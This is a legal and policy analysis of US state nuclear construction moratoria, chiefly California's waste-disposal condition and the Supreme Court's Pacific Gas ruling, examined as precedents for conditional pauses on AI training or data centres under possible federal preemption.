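# US state nuclear construction moratoria as precedents for conditional AI pauses

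## What the state laws require before a reactor can be built

Since the 1970s, a number of US states have passed laws that stop the construction of new nuclear power plants. California's 1976 law is a conditional moratorium, a legal halt that lasts until a stated condition is met. It bars new plants until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Some proposals for an AI pause (a halt to training or releasing more powerful AI systems, or to building the infrastructure for them) would set a condition in a similar way, but few people in the AI debate have cited the nuclear laws.

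### Spent fuel

Reactors must be refueled periodically, and the spent fuel removed from them is intensely radioactive. Spent fuel and similar material make up high-level waste, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. Justice Byron White explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), or *Pacific Gas* for short, that operators kept spent fuel in pools of water at the reactor site. The pools were small because the fuel was expected to leave soon for reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium. But by 1977 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, was describing commercial reprocessing as "indefinitely deferred", and it was still unavailable in the United States in 2020, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). The Court put the accumulated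 spent fuel at about 8,000 metric tons, with 72,000 projected for the year 2000.

California's laws treat the storage and disposal of spent fuel separately. Storage is temporary, in pools or dry casks. A reactor has to shut down when its pool is full, and operators also need enough spare room to unload the entire core for some inspections and emergencies. Disposal is permanent, and engineers had focused mostly on burying the waste in geological formations such as salt, though they had also considered sinking it into the deep seabed, leaving it under the ice of Greenland or Antarctica, and firing it into space. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1983, no permanent disposal facility had a licence.

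### Proposition 15 and its alternative

California's moratorium was the milder of two proposals. The stronger, Proposition 15, was an initiative on the June 1976 ballot that would have applied to both the state's existing nuclear plants and those under construction. Three plants then supplied about five percent of the state's electricity, and utilities were building four more large units, according to the California Secretary of State's *California Voters Pamphlet* (1976).

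Its first test concerned liability. Federal law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Unless Congress removed the cap or the operators waived it within a year, existing plants would have had to cut their output to 60 percent of the licensed level. The second test concerned safety. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature had to determine that comprehensive tests in actual operation had shown reactor safety systems to work, and that plants could store or dispose of their waste with no reasonable chance of a harmful escape. If the legislature had not found by June 1979 that it was reasonable to expect both findings, nobody could have built a new plant. If it had made no final determination by June 1981, existing plants would have lost a further 10 percent of their output each year until they closed. Opponents pointed out in the pamphlet that the two-thirds rule would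 let 14 of 120 legislators, just over a third of the state Senate, ban nuclear energy.

On 2 June, six days before the vote on Proposition 15, the legislature enacted three bills amending the Warren-Alquist Act. This 1974 statute requires a utility to get a certificate from the state's Energy Commission before building a power plant. Under the bills, the nuclear provisions would have no effect if Proposition 15 passed. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) suggested that the bills may have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was premature. The initiative lost by 67.5 to 32.5 percent, according to the ballot record *Nuclear Power Plants*.

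Proposition 15 would have had California judge whether a method of disposing of nuclear waste was safe. The enacted law leaves that judgment to the federal government, and California checks only that an approved method exists. A federal appeals court, in a passage the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, described the state's concern as "not with the adequacy of the method, but rather with its existence". The law survived in *Pacific Gas* only because the Supreme Court accepted that its purpose was economic.

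### The text of section 25524.2

California's disposal condition is section 25524.2 of its Public Resources Code. The current wording, as given in Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*, bars any new fission plant until the Energy Commission makes a multi-part finding.

Someone must have "developed" a disposal technology, but the section does not specify who. The United States, "through its authorized agency", must have approved it, so California does not control that part of the condition. There must also exist "a demonstrated technology or means", but the section does not define "demonstrated". The word could refer to a successful pilot test or to a repository that has taken in waste for years. The Court observed in *Pacific Gas* that California's interpretation would have been useful, but decided the case without one. The Energy Commission did not need to interpret the word when it first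 examined the question in January 1978. As a federal district judge recounted in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1979), the Commission concluded that it could not make the finding because federal agencies had approved no disposal technology.

The law defines "disposal" as a method for the "permanent and terminal disposition" of the waste, so pools and casks do not count, however long they last. A method can still qualify if it includes an approved process for retrieving the waste later. Facilities for applying the method do not have to be available when the Energy Commission makes its finding, so the law does not strictly require a working repository. It is less clear how a technology could be demonstrated with nowhere to apply it, though a pilot-scale test would seem to be enough.

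The halt continues after a positive finding while the legislature has a chance to review it. The Energy Commission must report the finding and its reasons to the legislature, then wait 100 legislative days (days on which the legislature sits). During that time, a majority of either house can reject the finding by a resolution that explains why and, as far as possible, how to correct the problem. The commission must then reconsider the finding. If it reaches the same conclusion, a second wait of 100 legislative days begins, and this time only a statute passed by both houses can void the finding. The legislature has no matching procedure when the commission makes a negative finding or no finding at all.

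Meanwhile, the Energy Commission must keep accepting applications, and other agencies may process their permits. But the Commission cannot issue the certificate, and nobody may start installing permanent equipment or structures.

The January 1978 result was not final either. Three utilities petitioned for reconsideration, and the Energy Commission refused in March because, it said, it had given the legislature only an advisory opinion. Ryan (1978), *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition Relating to Nuclear Reprocessing*, forwarded the order to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to the order, the statute sets no deadline for a final determination, and the Energy Commission could reopen the question on its own motion or on a petition with significant new evidence.

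The law also exempted plants that already existed or were substantially built by June 1976. The current text names four reactors, Diablo Canyon Units 1 and 2 and San Onofre Units 2 and 3. All four entered service after the moratorium began, between 1983 and 1986. According to California Energy Commission figures, their combined capacity was 4,310 megawatts, about three times that of the plants operating in June 1976.

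Section 25524.1(b) covers the interim handling of spent fuel. It requires the Energy Commission to find, plant by plant, that adequate reprocessing or federally approved storage will be in operation by the time the plant needs it, with room kept free on site for a full reactor core (FindLaw). An applicant could in principle meet this requirement by arranging enough storage, but that would not help the next applicant. Under section 25524.2, a single finding would meet that section's requirement for every plant in the state, and no applicant can obtain that finding by improving its own plant.

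Section 25524.1(a) also sets a reprocessing condition, but it covers only plants "requiring the reprocessing of fuel rods". In 1978 the Energy Commission concluded that the condition did not apply, because reprocessing was neither required by federal rules nor technically necessary to operate a plant. Summaries often misdescribe the condition. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's bill analysis *AB 2647* (2026) presents it as a bar on any new fission plant.

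### Six questions to put to a moratorium

Laws called moratoria can work very differently. The table compares section 25524.2 with Proposition 15 on six questions that cover most of the differences. The certifying body is the agency or legislature that decides whether the condition is met.

| Question | Section 25524.2 | Proposition 15 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law halt? | Certification and construction of new fission plants, apart from four named reactors | New plants and, by stages, the operation of existing ones |
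| What must someone show? | That a federally approved, demonstrated disposal method exists | Full compensation for accident victims, working safety systems, and waste with no reasonable chance of harmful escape |
| Who is the certifying body? | The Energy Commission, subject to the legislature's veto | Two-thirds of each house; a California court on compensation |
| Who can bring the condition about? | The federal government | Congress or the operators on liability; industry and federal agencies on safety and waste |
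| Is there a deadline? | No | June 1977, June 1979 and June 1981, each with automatic restrictions |
| Who can undo the halt without meeting the condition? | The legislature by ordinary statute, Congress, or the courts | Voters, Congress or the courts; the legislature could amend only by two-thirds and in line with the measure's aims |

California's waste condition requires federal approval of a disposal method, which neither the state nor a utility that wants to build can provide. The third bill of 1976, which became section 25524.3, set a different condition. It blocked certification of plants proposed after 1 January 1980 until the Energy Commission had studied whether reactors should be built underground or behind earth banks, and the legislature had evaluated the study. The commission controlled its own part of this condition, and by September 1978 it had adopted the study and concluded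 that new rules were unwarranted. It has never made the disposal finding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy. A study is much easier to finish than a programme for disposing of nuclear waste, so the difference in control explains only part of the difference in outcome.

California's condition is an exit condition, meaning a finding or event that ends a halt already in force. An entry condition starts a halt, as when an AI model passes a danger threshold set in law. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear or the certifying body does nothing, because an exit condition then keeps the halt in place, while an entry condition usually lets the activity continue. Drafters can reverse the default for entry conditions, as Proposition 15 did. It would have halted new plants if the legislature had failed to act by June 1979, and a later finding would apparently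 have lifted the halt.

### The other states

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?*, from a think tank that favours advanced reactors, sorts the state laws into four types:

- **Waste condition.** California's section 25524.2 is the example here. The Alliance describes the type as a halt until a permanent federal repository exists, which is stricter than California's wording.
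- **Legislative approval.** Rhode Island requires its legislature to approve the siting and construction of a nuclear plant.
- **Referendum.** Massachusetts requires a statewide vote.
- **Outright ban.** Minnesota prohibits new reactors, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024).

Only the first type of law depends on a fact about the world. Legislators or voters can end the second and third types whenever enough of them want a reactor, and an outright ban ends only if it is repealed. Whether Minnesota's law is an outright ban is disputed. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes the law as resting on the need for a federally approved disposal facility. Both descriptions could be right if waste was the reason for the ban but the law doesn't make a disposal facility a condition for lifting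 it.

Several states combine types of requirement. Maine requires a statewide vote, a ruling by its utilities commission that the proposed disposal method meets federal standards, and a permanent waste facility in full operation by the time the plant is complete. That last requirement is much stricter than California's. Oregon requires both a federal repository and a popular vote. In Massachusetts, voters must approve the plant, and then both houses of the legislature must certify a federally approved disposal pathway and plans for emergencies and decommissioning.

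Counts of these laws vary. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 16 states that have restricted new reactors since the 1970s: nine with statewide moratoria as of September 2024, four that had repealed theirs, and three (New York, Connecticut and Illinois) that allowed some construction within limits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts 14 but doesn't list them all. It most likely leaves out New York, whose remaining restriction covers only the Long Island area, and Connecticut, which allows new reactors at its one operating plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists those two separately, and its other lists, eight states with moratoria and six with repeals, also add up to 14.

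The first moratoria came before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, although the Institute also names the loss of public confidence after the accident as one of the main catalysts for the moratoria. The accident may well have helped later laws to pass, but Rhode Island had acted in 1974 and California in 1976. The Environmental Law Reporter noted at the time that campaigners had put similar measures on the November 1976 ballot in Oregon and Colorado and were promoting others in about 20 more states. The Energy Commission made its first negative finding in January 1978, more than a year before the accident.

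## Why the Supreme Court upheld California's law, and what that means for state action on AI

In 1978 Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison asked a federal court to strike down the moratorium. They argued that federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme, preempted, or overrode, the state law. They won in the district court but lost on appeal. In April 1983 all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with California. The federal government had supported the utilities, while about 30 states had supported California. The ruling is narrower than the vote suggests, because the Court also said that federal law would have preempted a moratorium based on safety.

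### How the Atomic Energy Act divides authority

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences. It gave a federal agency exclusive control over nuclear materials, but no authority to decide whether a particular plant was worth building. States had long made that decision for power plants of every kind, and section 271 of the act preserved existing authority over the "generation, sale, or transmission" of nuclear electricity.

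In 1959, Congress divided federal and state authority more clearly. It allowed the federal regulator to transfer supervision of some radioactive materials to the states, but kept reactor construction and operation under federal control. Under section 274(k), states could still regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", and much of the later litigation has been about the word "purposes".

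Minnesota set stricter limits than the federal ones on radioactive releases from a nuclear plant. A federal appeals court struck the limits down in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the next year. According to *State Power and Preemption in the Nuclear Energy Field* (1984), a law journal note, states then turned to problems other than radiation from plants. They passed siting laws, tried to influence federal licensing, and eventually proposed moratoria.

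The federal government controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need more generating capacity, what type of plant to allow, how to use their land and what utilities may charge. By 1983 the Court could call this basic division "not particularly controversial". It read the act this way partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not consider whether a plant made economic sense. If states could not consider it either, nobody would, and the Court found it "almost inconceivable" that Congress had meant to leave such a gap.

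### Why the utilities could sue before any refusal

Neither utility had an application pending, and California argued that the case was premature. Courts judge the timing of a challenge by whether the issue is fit for a decision and how much hardship a delay would cause. Preemption was fit for a decision because it was mostly a question of law. Delay would also have been expensive, since a new reactor needed 12 to 14 years of planning and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before filing a notice that it intended to apply. The utilities would have had to keep spending for years in the hope that the Energy Commission would make its finding or that a court would void the law.

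The Court declined to rule on the separate requirement for interim storage, because the Energy Commission applied it plant by plant and might never find a plant's storage inadequate.

An AI developer could make a similar hardship argument against a state halt on training, since companies commit money to chips and buildings well before a training run begins. A law that let a state agency refuse models case by case would probably be harder to challenge in advance.

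### The three arguments for preemption

The utilities first argued that California had entered an occupied field, a subject that federal law governs so fully that states may not regulate it at all. California's broadest answer was that a state may forbid new plants until the federal government satisfies its safety concerns. The Court rejected this answer, so the law needed a rationale other than safety. A moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would fall inside the occupied field, contradict the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's judgment that construction could continue, and work against the Atomic Energy Act's aim of making nuclear power safe enough for wide use.

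California had a non-safety reason on record. In 1976 the Assembly committee that proposed the bills had reported that the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". It explained that without a disposal method, full storage pools for spent fuel could lead to unpredictable costs or shutdowns.

The utilities gave several reasons to doubt this account. They argued that the law did not address what disposal would cost, but the Court replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method. The law also left California utilities free to build reactors in other states, though the Court saw no sign that they planned to. The utilities noted that the state's Public Utilities Commission could already reject uneconomic plants one at a time. The Court answered that the waste problem did not vary from plant to plant, so a legislature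 could settle it for all of them at once. Finally, the utilities cited Proposition 15 and the companion law on underground reactors, in which safety was an explicit concern, but the Court said those measures were not before it.

The Court conceded that the evidence on whether legislators acted mainly for economic reasons was open to "varying interpretation", but gave two reasons for not looking further. First, legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so it is hard to establish a single motive. Second, the search would have been pointless, because California could have halted nuclear construction anyway by refusing each plant on economic grounds. The Court therefore accepted the state's "avowed economic purpose".

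The second argument was that the moratorium conflicted with federal decisions about waste. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop licensing reactors until it determined that a permanent disposal method existed. The commission refused this request, which was close to a national version of California's condition. But the Court said that federal permission to build a reactor did not oblige anyone to build one, so a utility could comply with both governments. The commission had also considered only safety, while California's stated concern was cost.

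While the case was pending, Senator James McClure proposed an amendment to the bill that became the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set up a federal programme for waste repositories. The amendment declared that the act satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology and facilities. Had it become law, the utilities could have argued that California's condition was met before anyone had disposed of any waste. The Senate adopted it without debate. Speakers at House hearings urged Congress to drop the language so that it would not affect the case, and the House did. The bill's manager, Representative Richard Ottinger, said the aim was "to insure that there be no preemption". The final act followed the House version, and the Court would not read into it something that Congress had considered and rejected. If a state's exit condition depends on federal action, Congress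 could pass a similar amendment declaring the condition met.

The utilities' third argument was that the moratorium frustrated the federal aim of promoting nuclear power. The Court agreed that promotion was still a primary purpose of the Atomic Energy Act and said the argument had "considerable force". But it found that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power regardless of the consequences, and had left states enough authority for nuclear development "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons". If that undercut a federal goal, Congress could change the arrangement.

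### The dispute over purpose

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought the Court's remarks about safety were unnecessary and wrong. He argued that the federal government had occupied only the question of how to build and operate a reactor safely. A state could still decide whether to allow one at all, and could refuse "for any reason", including fear of a meltdown. Federal regulators did not compare the dangers of nuclear power with those of a state's other options. If the state could not do so either, the decision would fall to the utility that wanted to build. Blackmun added that a moratorium limits nuclear power to the same degree whatever the legislature's motive.

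The law professor Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, sided with Blackmun and called the distinction between economic and safety regulation a fiction. This criticism has some merit, since the legislature wrote the law as a milder substitute for a safety initiative, and waste is expensive to manage largely because it is dangerous. But California did not invent the economic rationale for the lawsuit, since the committee report dates from the year the law passed. Tarlock thought the ruling gave other states a "draftsman's roadmap", but warned that later courts might not accept a declared purpose without question.

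The Court returned to the question in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had imposed a one-year moratorium on uranium mining in 1982, then extended it until the legislature set up a permitting programme by statute, which it had never done. The ban is therefore another conditional moratorium, though the state can end this one by itself. A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit argued that Virginia was really targeting two later steps, milling the ore and storing the radioactive waste, both of which federal law regulates for safety. At that stage of the case, Virginia did not contest this claim about its motive.

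Virginia won 6–3, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for three justices that preemption of this kind has generally depended on "what the State did, not why it did it" (FindLaw text). He feared that examining legislators' motives would make them more secretive. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, thought it was enough that federal law does not regulate mining on private land. She thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive went too far.

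Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent that a state may not use its power over one activity to regulate another that federal law has occupied. Otherwise, he wrote, federal law would stop only a state "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose in the statute". He cited two appeals court decisions that support Tarlock's warning. In 2004 a court rejected Utah's attempts to block a spent fuel site, which included restricting municipal services and removing its investors' limited liability. In 2013 another court found that a Vermont law was a pretext for regulating radiation safety.

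*Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted* (Hammond 2019) concluded that the proper role of legislative purpose was still unclear. It is clearer for reactors, because all three opinions left *Pacific Gas* in place, although Gorsuch doubted that the text of the Atomic Energy Act called for that case's inquiry into purpose. A state that openly bans new reactors on radiation safety grounds would still take a serious legal risk.

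### What federal law says about state AI rules

The Atomic Energy Act does not govern AI, so the safety half of *Pacific Gas* matters for a state AI pause only if Congress creates something similar. By early December 2026 it had passed no general law preempting state regulation of AI. (A federal moratorium, such as the data centre bill proposed in Congress, would avoid the problem, because preemption restricts only states.)

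Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to pause them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Supporters of preemption then failed to add it to that December's defence bill.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on 11 December. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked two federal agencies to look at preempting particular kinds of state rules, and called for a draft bill. The order could not displace state law by itself. Preemption has to come from federal law made through the constitutional process, as Gorsuch stressed in *Virginia Uranium*, and a president's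 policy of AI "dominance" is not such a law. Agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within powers that Congress has given them.

The first big court case does not appear to rest on preemption, which is roughly what one would expect when there is no federal AI statute to invoke. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's grounds as free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The Justice Department's complaint alleges an equal protection violation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

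Two federal proposals from 2026 would limit states' power to regulate AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

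### Training bans and data centre limits

A state could, for now, openly give safety as its reason for banning the training of AI models above a certain size until an agency certified that developers could control them. Congress has not given any federal agency exclusive control over the safety of AI models, so the state would not need an economic rationale like California's to avoid field preemption.

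That would change under something like the Senate draft. An explicit preemption clause could settle the matter, depending on its wording. Without one, companies could argue that a state ban conflicts with a federal decision to allow a model. The state could reply, as California did, that federal permission does not oblige anyone to act. But when the Court accepted that reply, states had long decided which power plants to allow, and they have no comparable history of deciding which AI models companies may develop.

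A limit on data centres because of their demands on power and land is much closer to what the Court protected in 1983. The December 2025 order also treats such a limit differently, because the draft bill it called for was not to preempt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general reforms to permitting. The Center for American Progress argued in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the order does not honour the administration's promise to exempt data centre laws. The text partly supports that criticism, since the exception applies only to the proposed legislation and not to the sections on lawsuits and funding. Permitting reform could also be a large loophole if Congress used it to set deadlines that a state pause would break.

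New York and Texas are imposing such limits through powers over land or electricity that states held long before the AI boom. New York has paused permits for one year, and Texas has frozen grid approvals. New York's pause ends on a set date, so it is not a conditional moratorium like California's. Maine's governor vetoed a data centre bill, which shows that a pause can fail in state politics before federal law becomes an issue. Grid measures also carry a federal risk, because the Supreme Court recognised broad federal authority over electricity sent between states in *Pacific Gas*. Texas is less exposed than most states because its main grid is largely separate from its neighbours' and mostly outside that authority.

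A harder case is a state that restricts data centres, citing power and land, when its legislators are really worried about advanced AI. Today that motive would not create a preemption problem. If Congress took over AI safety, the opinions in *Virginia Uranium* would suggest different answers. Building a data centre comes before training a model, much as mining uranium comes before milling it. Under Ginsburg's approach, a state may regulate the earlier activity even if this prevents a later one that federal law controls. Under Roberts's, a court would consider the law's purpose, and sponsors' speeches about superintelligence could lead it to find the law preempted. No court has yet applied either approach to AI.

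Basing a halt on power and land also affects when it can end. If a state stops data centres because its grid is short of capacity, new power plants remove the reason for the halt, whether or not AI has become safer. Keeping the halt after that would invite the charge that grid capacity was a pretext. California had less of this difficulty because the lack of a disposal method was both an economic problem and a safety problem. The equivalent for AI is not obvious. It might be uninsurable liability, where the cost comes directly from the danger, but a law based on that would look more like safety regulation than a law limiting power use would.

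### Other constitutional limits

Even without preemption, the Commerce Clause limits state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. In 1982, federal appeals courts struck down Illinois and Washington bans on radioactive waste from other states, partly for this reason. California's moratorium applied only to plants inside the state. Similarly, a state's halt on training within its borders is easier to defend than a ban on models trained elsewhere. Developers might also bring free speech claims against a training ban, as xAI has against Colorado's law.

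### The argument for federal control

The December 2025 order argues for a single national standard on the usual grounds that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. Supporters of a pause have another reason to prefer federal action. A reactor mostly endangers the region it serves, but a model trained in one state can be used in all of them. If one state bans training, developers can move the work to another, and the risk remains.

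The main reply is that Congress rarely takes a subject away from the states without regulating it in their place. When it took reactor safety from them, a federal agency was already licensing reactors, but LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". There are exceptions, such as in 1978, when Congress barred states from regulating airline fares while it was dismantling its own fare controls. When a statute is unclear, courts can presume that Congress did not intend to leave a regulatory gap, as the Supreme Court did in *Pacific Gas*, but they cannot easily do so when the statute plainly creates one.

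The reply is weaker against the 2026 drafts, which offer a replacement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the duties in the June draft as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. LawAI opposed that draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports another objection, that the draft would set a federal maximum on regulation where states now set a minimum.

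The duties on the Forum's list for the federal replacement include no power to stop anything, which is the important point for a state that wants a conditional moratorium. If the final preemption clause covered state training bans, the June approach could require developers to report more but leave no government, state or federal, with clear authority under the act to halt a training run. The September draft would at least let the federal government block a model.

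## What the moratoria did and how they have ended

California's condition had still not been met by December 2026, half a century after the legislature set it. Neither the Energy Commission nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists, as the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications noted in its June 2026 analysis of AB 2647, a bill on new reactors. Several other states have lifted or loosened their restrictions since 2016, each by changing the law.

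### The federal repository programme

The Energy Commission expected a shorter wait. The March 1978 order that Ryan forwarded listed the federal steps that would lead the commission to reconsider the question. The commission expected environmental standards and design rules for a repository by 1979, and an experimental underground facility, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, by the mid-1980s. The plant opened in New Mexico in 1999. It takes waste from nuclear weapons work, and Congress has barred spent fuel from it.

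The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to find repository sites and assigned their licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department was to start taking spent fuel from utilities by 1998. At first it compared several sites, but in 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. Congress approved the site in 2002 over Nevada's formal objection, and the department applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. The government has since paid utilities billions of dollars in damages for missing the 1998 deadline.

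The Senate committee's list of the programme's problems includes technical challenges and persistent weaknesses in quality assurance, along with legal disputes, poor management and rising costs. In 2004 a federal appeals court threw out part of the radiation standard for Yucca Mountain because it covered only the first 10,000 years, although scientific advisers had warned that doses could peak much later. Regulators then extended the standard to a million years.

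But no safety finding stopped the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff finished their safety review in 2015 and concluded that the design met most of the requirements. They advised against authorising construction mainly because the Department of Energy did not control the necessary land and water rights, which Nevada did not want to help it get. This is some evidence that politics was the larger obstacle, but it is not conclusive, because Nevada had raised more than 200 objections to the application and no hearing has resolved them.

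Meanwhile the waste has grown from the 8,000 metric tons that the Supreme Court mentioned in 1983 to about 95,000, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

### Would Finland's repository count?

Finland has come much further with its repository, Onkalo, which lies about 430 metres down in the bedrock of Olkiluoto island. The company Posiva plans to seal spent fuel in copper canisters and pack them in clay there. The government granted an operating licence on 22 October 2026 for up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters.

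Posiva has not yet buried any spent fuel at Onkalo. The Finnish nuclear regulator must first inspect the facility, and Posiva has given no detailed schedule for starting, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027. In late November, Posiva was still running trials and had just made its first test delivery of a transfer cask to the plant that will package the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026).

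If Onkalo opens and works, someone would have "developed" a disposal method, and the developer need not be American. The method could also reasonably be called "demonstrated", at least as a way of packaging and burying fuel. If that word required showing by experience that a canister will last 100,000 years, no repository could ever qualify. Finnish law bars imports of nuclear waste for disposal, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026), but this would not matter because the California section does not require an available facility.

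The condition would still be unmet because approval has to come from a United States agency, not a Finnish regulator. A federal agency could in principle endorse the Finnish method without a site of its own, but in practice the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules on applications for particular sites. Much of the safety case for ancient Finnish bedrock would not apply to the volcanic rock of Yucca Mountain.

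The closest thing to a general federal approval came in 1984, when the commission found "reasonable assurance" that disposal in a mined repository was technically feasible. California has not treated this as enough, which seems right on the wording, because finding that disposal is feasible is weaker than approving a demonstrated method.

A finding based on Onkalo would also do little about the problem legislators described in 1976, because California's utilities would still have nowhere to send their fuel. Either house could reject the finding for that reason.

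Finland's experience is evidence that a country can get a repository past an independent regulator, but that doing so takes a very long time. Preparations took more than 40 years. The ministry first asked for the regulator's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026, and the regulator published its assessment that August. The process took this long even though the host municipality had accepted the project.

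### The odds after 50 years

California's condition has gone unmet for 50 years, which puts a rough upper limit on the yearly chance of meeting it. If that chance was the same every year, *p*, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. This equals 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.058. If the yearly chance had been above about 5.8 percent, a wait this long would have happened less than one time in 20.

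The 5.8 percent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. A yearly chance of 1 percent would produce 50 straight failures about 60 percent of the time, so the record is also consistent with that figure. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to wait another decade, because the chance of success within ten years is about 45 percent at 5.8 percent a year and just under 10 percent at 1 percent a year.

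The assumption that the chance of success is constant is also doubtful. A repository needs a site, a design, a licence and funding, roughly in that order, so success was practically impossible in 1980, when nobody had chosen a site. The chance was presumably highest while the Yucca Mountain application was moving forward, and it fell sharply when the money ran out. Those early years are therefore weak evidence about the chance today. Counting only from the missed deadline of 1998 gives 28 failures and a limit of about 10 percent a year.

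States waiting for the same federal repository are not independent cases, so adding other states does not justify a tighter limit. Ten states that each waited 50 years would supply 500 failures and bring the limit down to about 0.6 percent only if their outcomes were independent. A single federal decision could satisfy most of their waste conditions at about the same time, and a single failure in Washington holds all of them up, so for this purpose the ten states count as one trial.

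### Reactor orders and cancellations

The moratoria explain at most part of the lack of new reactors. American utilities ordered roughly 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975, the year before California acted. They ordered about nine more by 1978 and then none for decades. They eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, while interest rates and construction costs had risen.

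The collapse was just as visible in states without moratoria. Between 1982 and 1984 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, cancelled eight unfinished reactors in Tennessee and Mississippi. A group of public utilities in Washington State dropped two reactors in 1982 and then defaulted on the bonds that had paid for them. An Indiana utility abandoned its Marble Hill plant in 1984 after spending about $2.5 billion.

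Few new reactors were built later even in states that allowed them. The U.S. Department of Energy describes Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, completed in 2024, as the first new reactors built in the country in more than 30 years. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017, after spending about $9 billion. For most of the past 50 years, the moratoria had little to block because few utilities wanted to build reactors in any state.

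California is a harder case because its utilities did have plans. In *Pacific Gas*, the trial court found that the state's nuclear laws, together with the Energy Commission's failure to make the required findings, had made further investment "an unreasonable risk". It also found that the utilities would revive their plans if the courts struck down those laws "and other provisions". This suggests that the laws were stopping real projects.

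The evidence on the other side came from the utilities, which told the Supreme Court that they would not try to build nuclear plants in California again until courts had reviewed and "at least largely invalidated" the state's certification system. California argued that a ruling against the moratorium would therefore change nothing. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the certification rules mostly required companies to supply information and were unlikely to deter them as much as a ban would. It called the state's doubts about the utilities' intentions "greatly exaggerated".

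The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the trial court's finding covered more than the moratorium. Both sides also had reason to slant their accounts, since the utilities needed to show that the law was hurting them and the state needed to show that striking it down would not help. Because California won, nobody found out what the utilities would have done without the law.

### Sundesert

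The best evidence that the moratorium stopped a particular plant is Sundesert, which San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build in the desert near Blythe. The company began planning it in 1972 and filed its notice of intention in February 1976, four months before the moratorium. According to the Online Archive of California's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*, the $3 billion project was to have two 950-megawatt units, entering service in 1985 and 1988.

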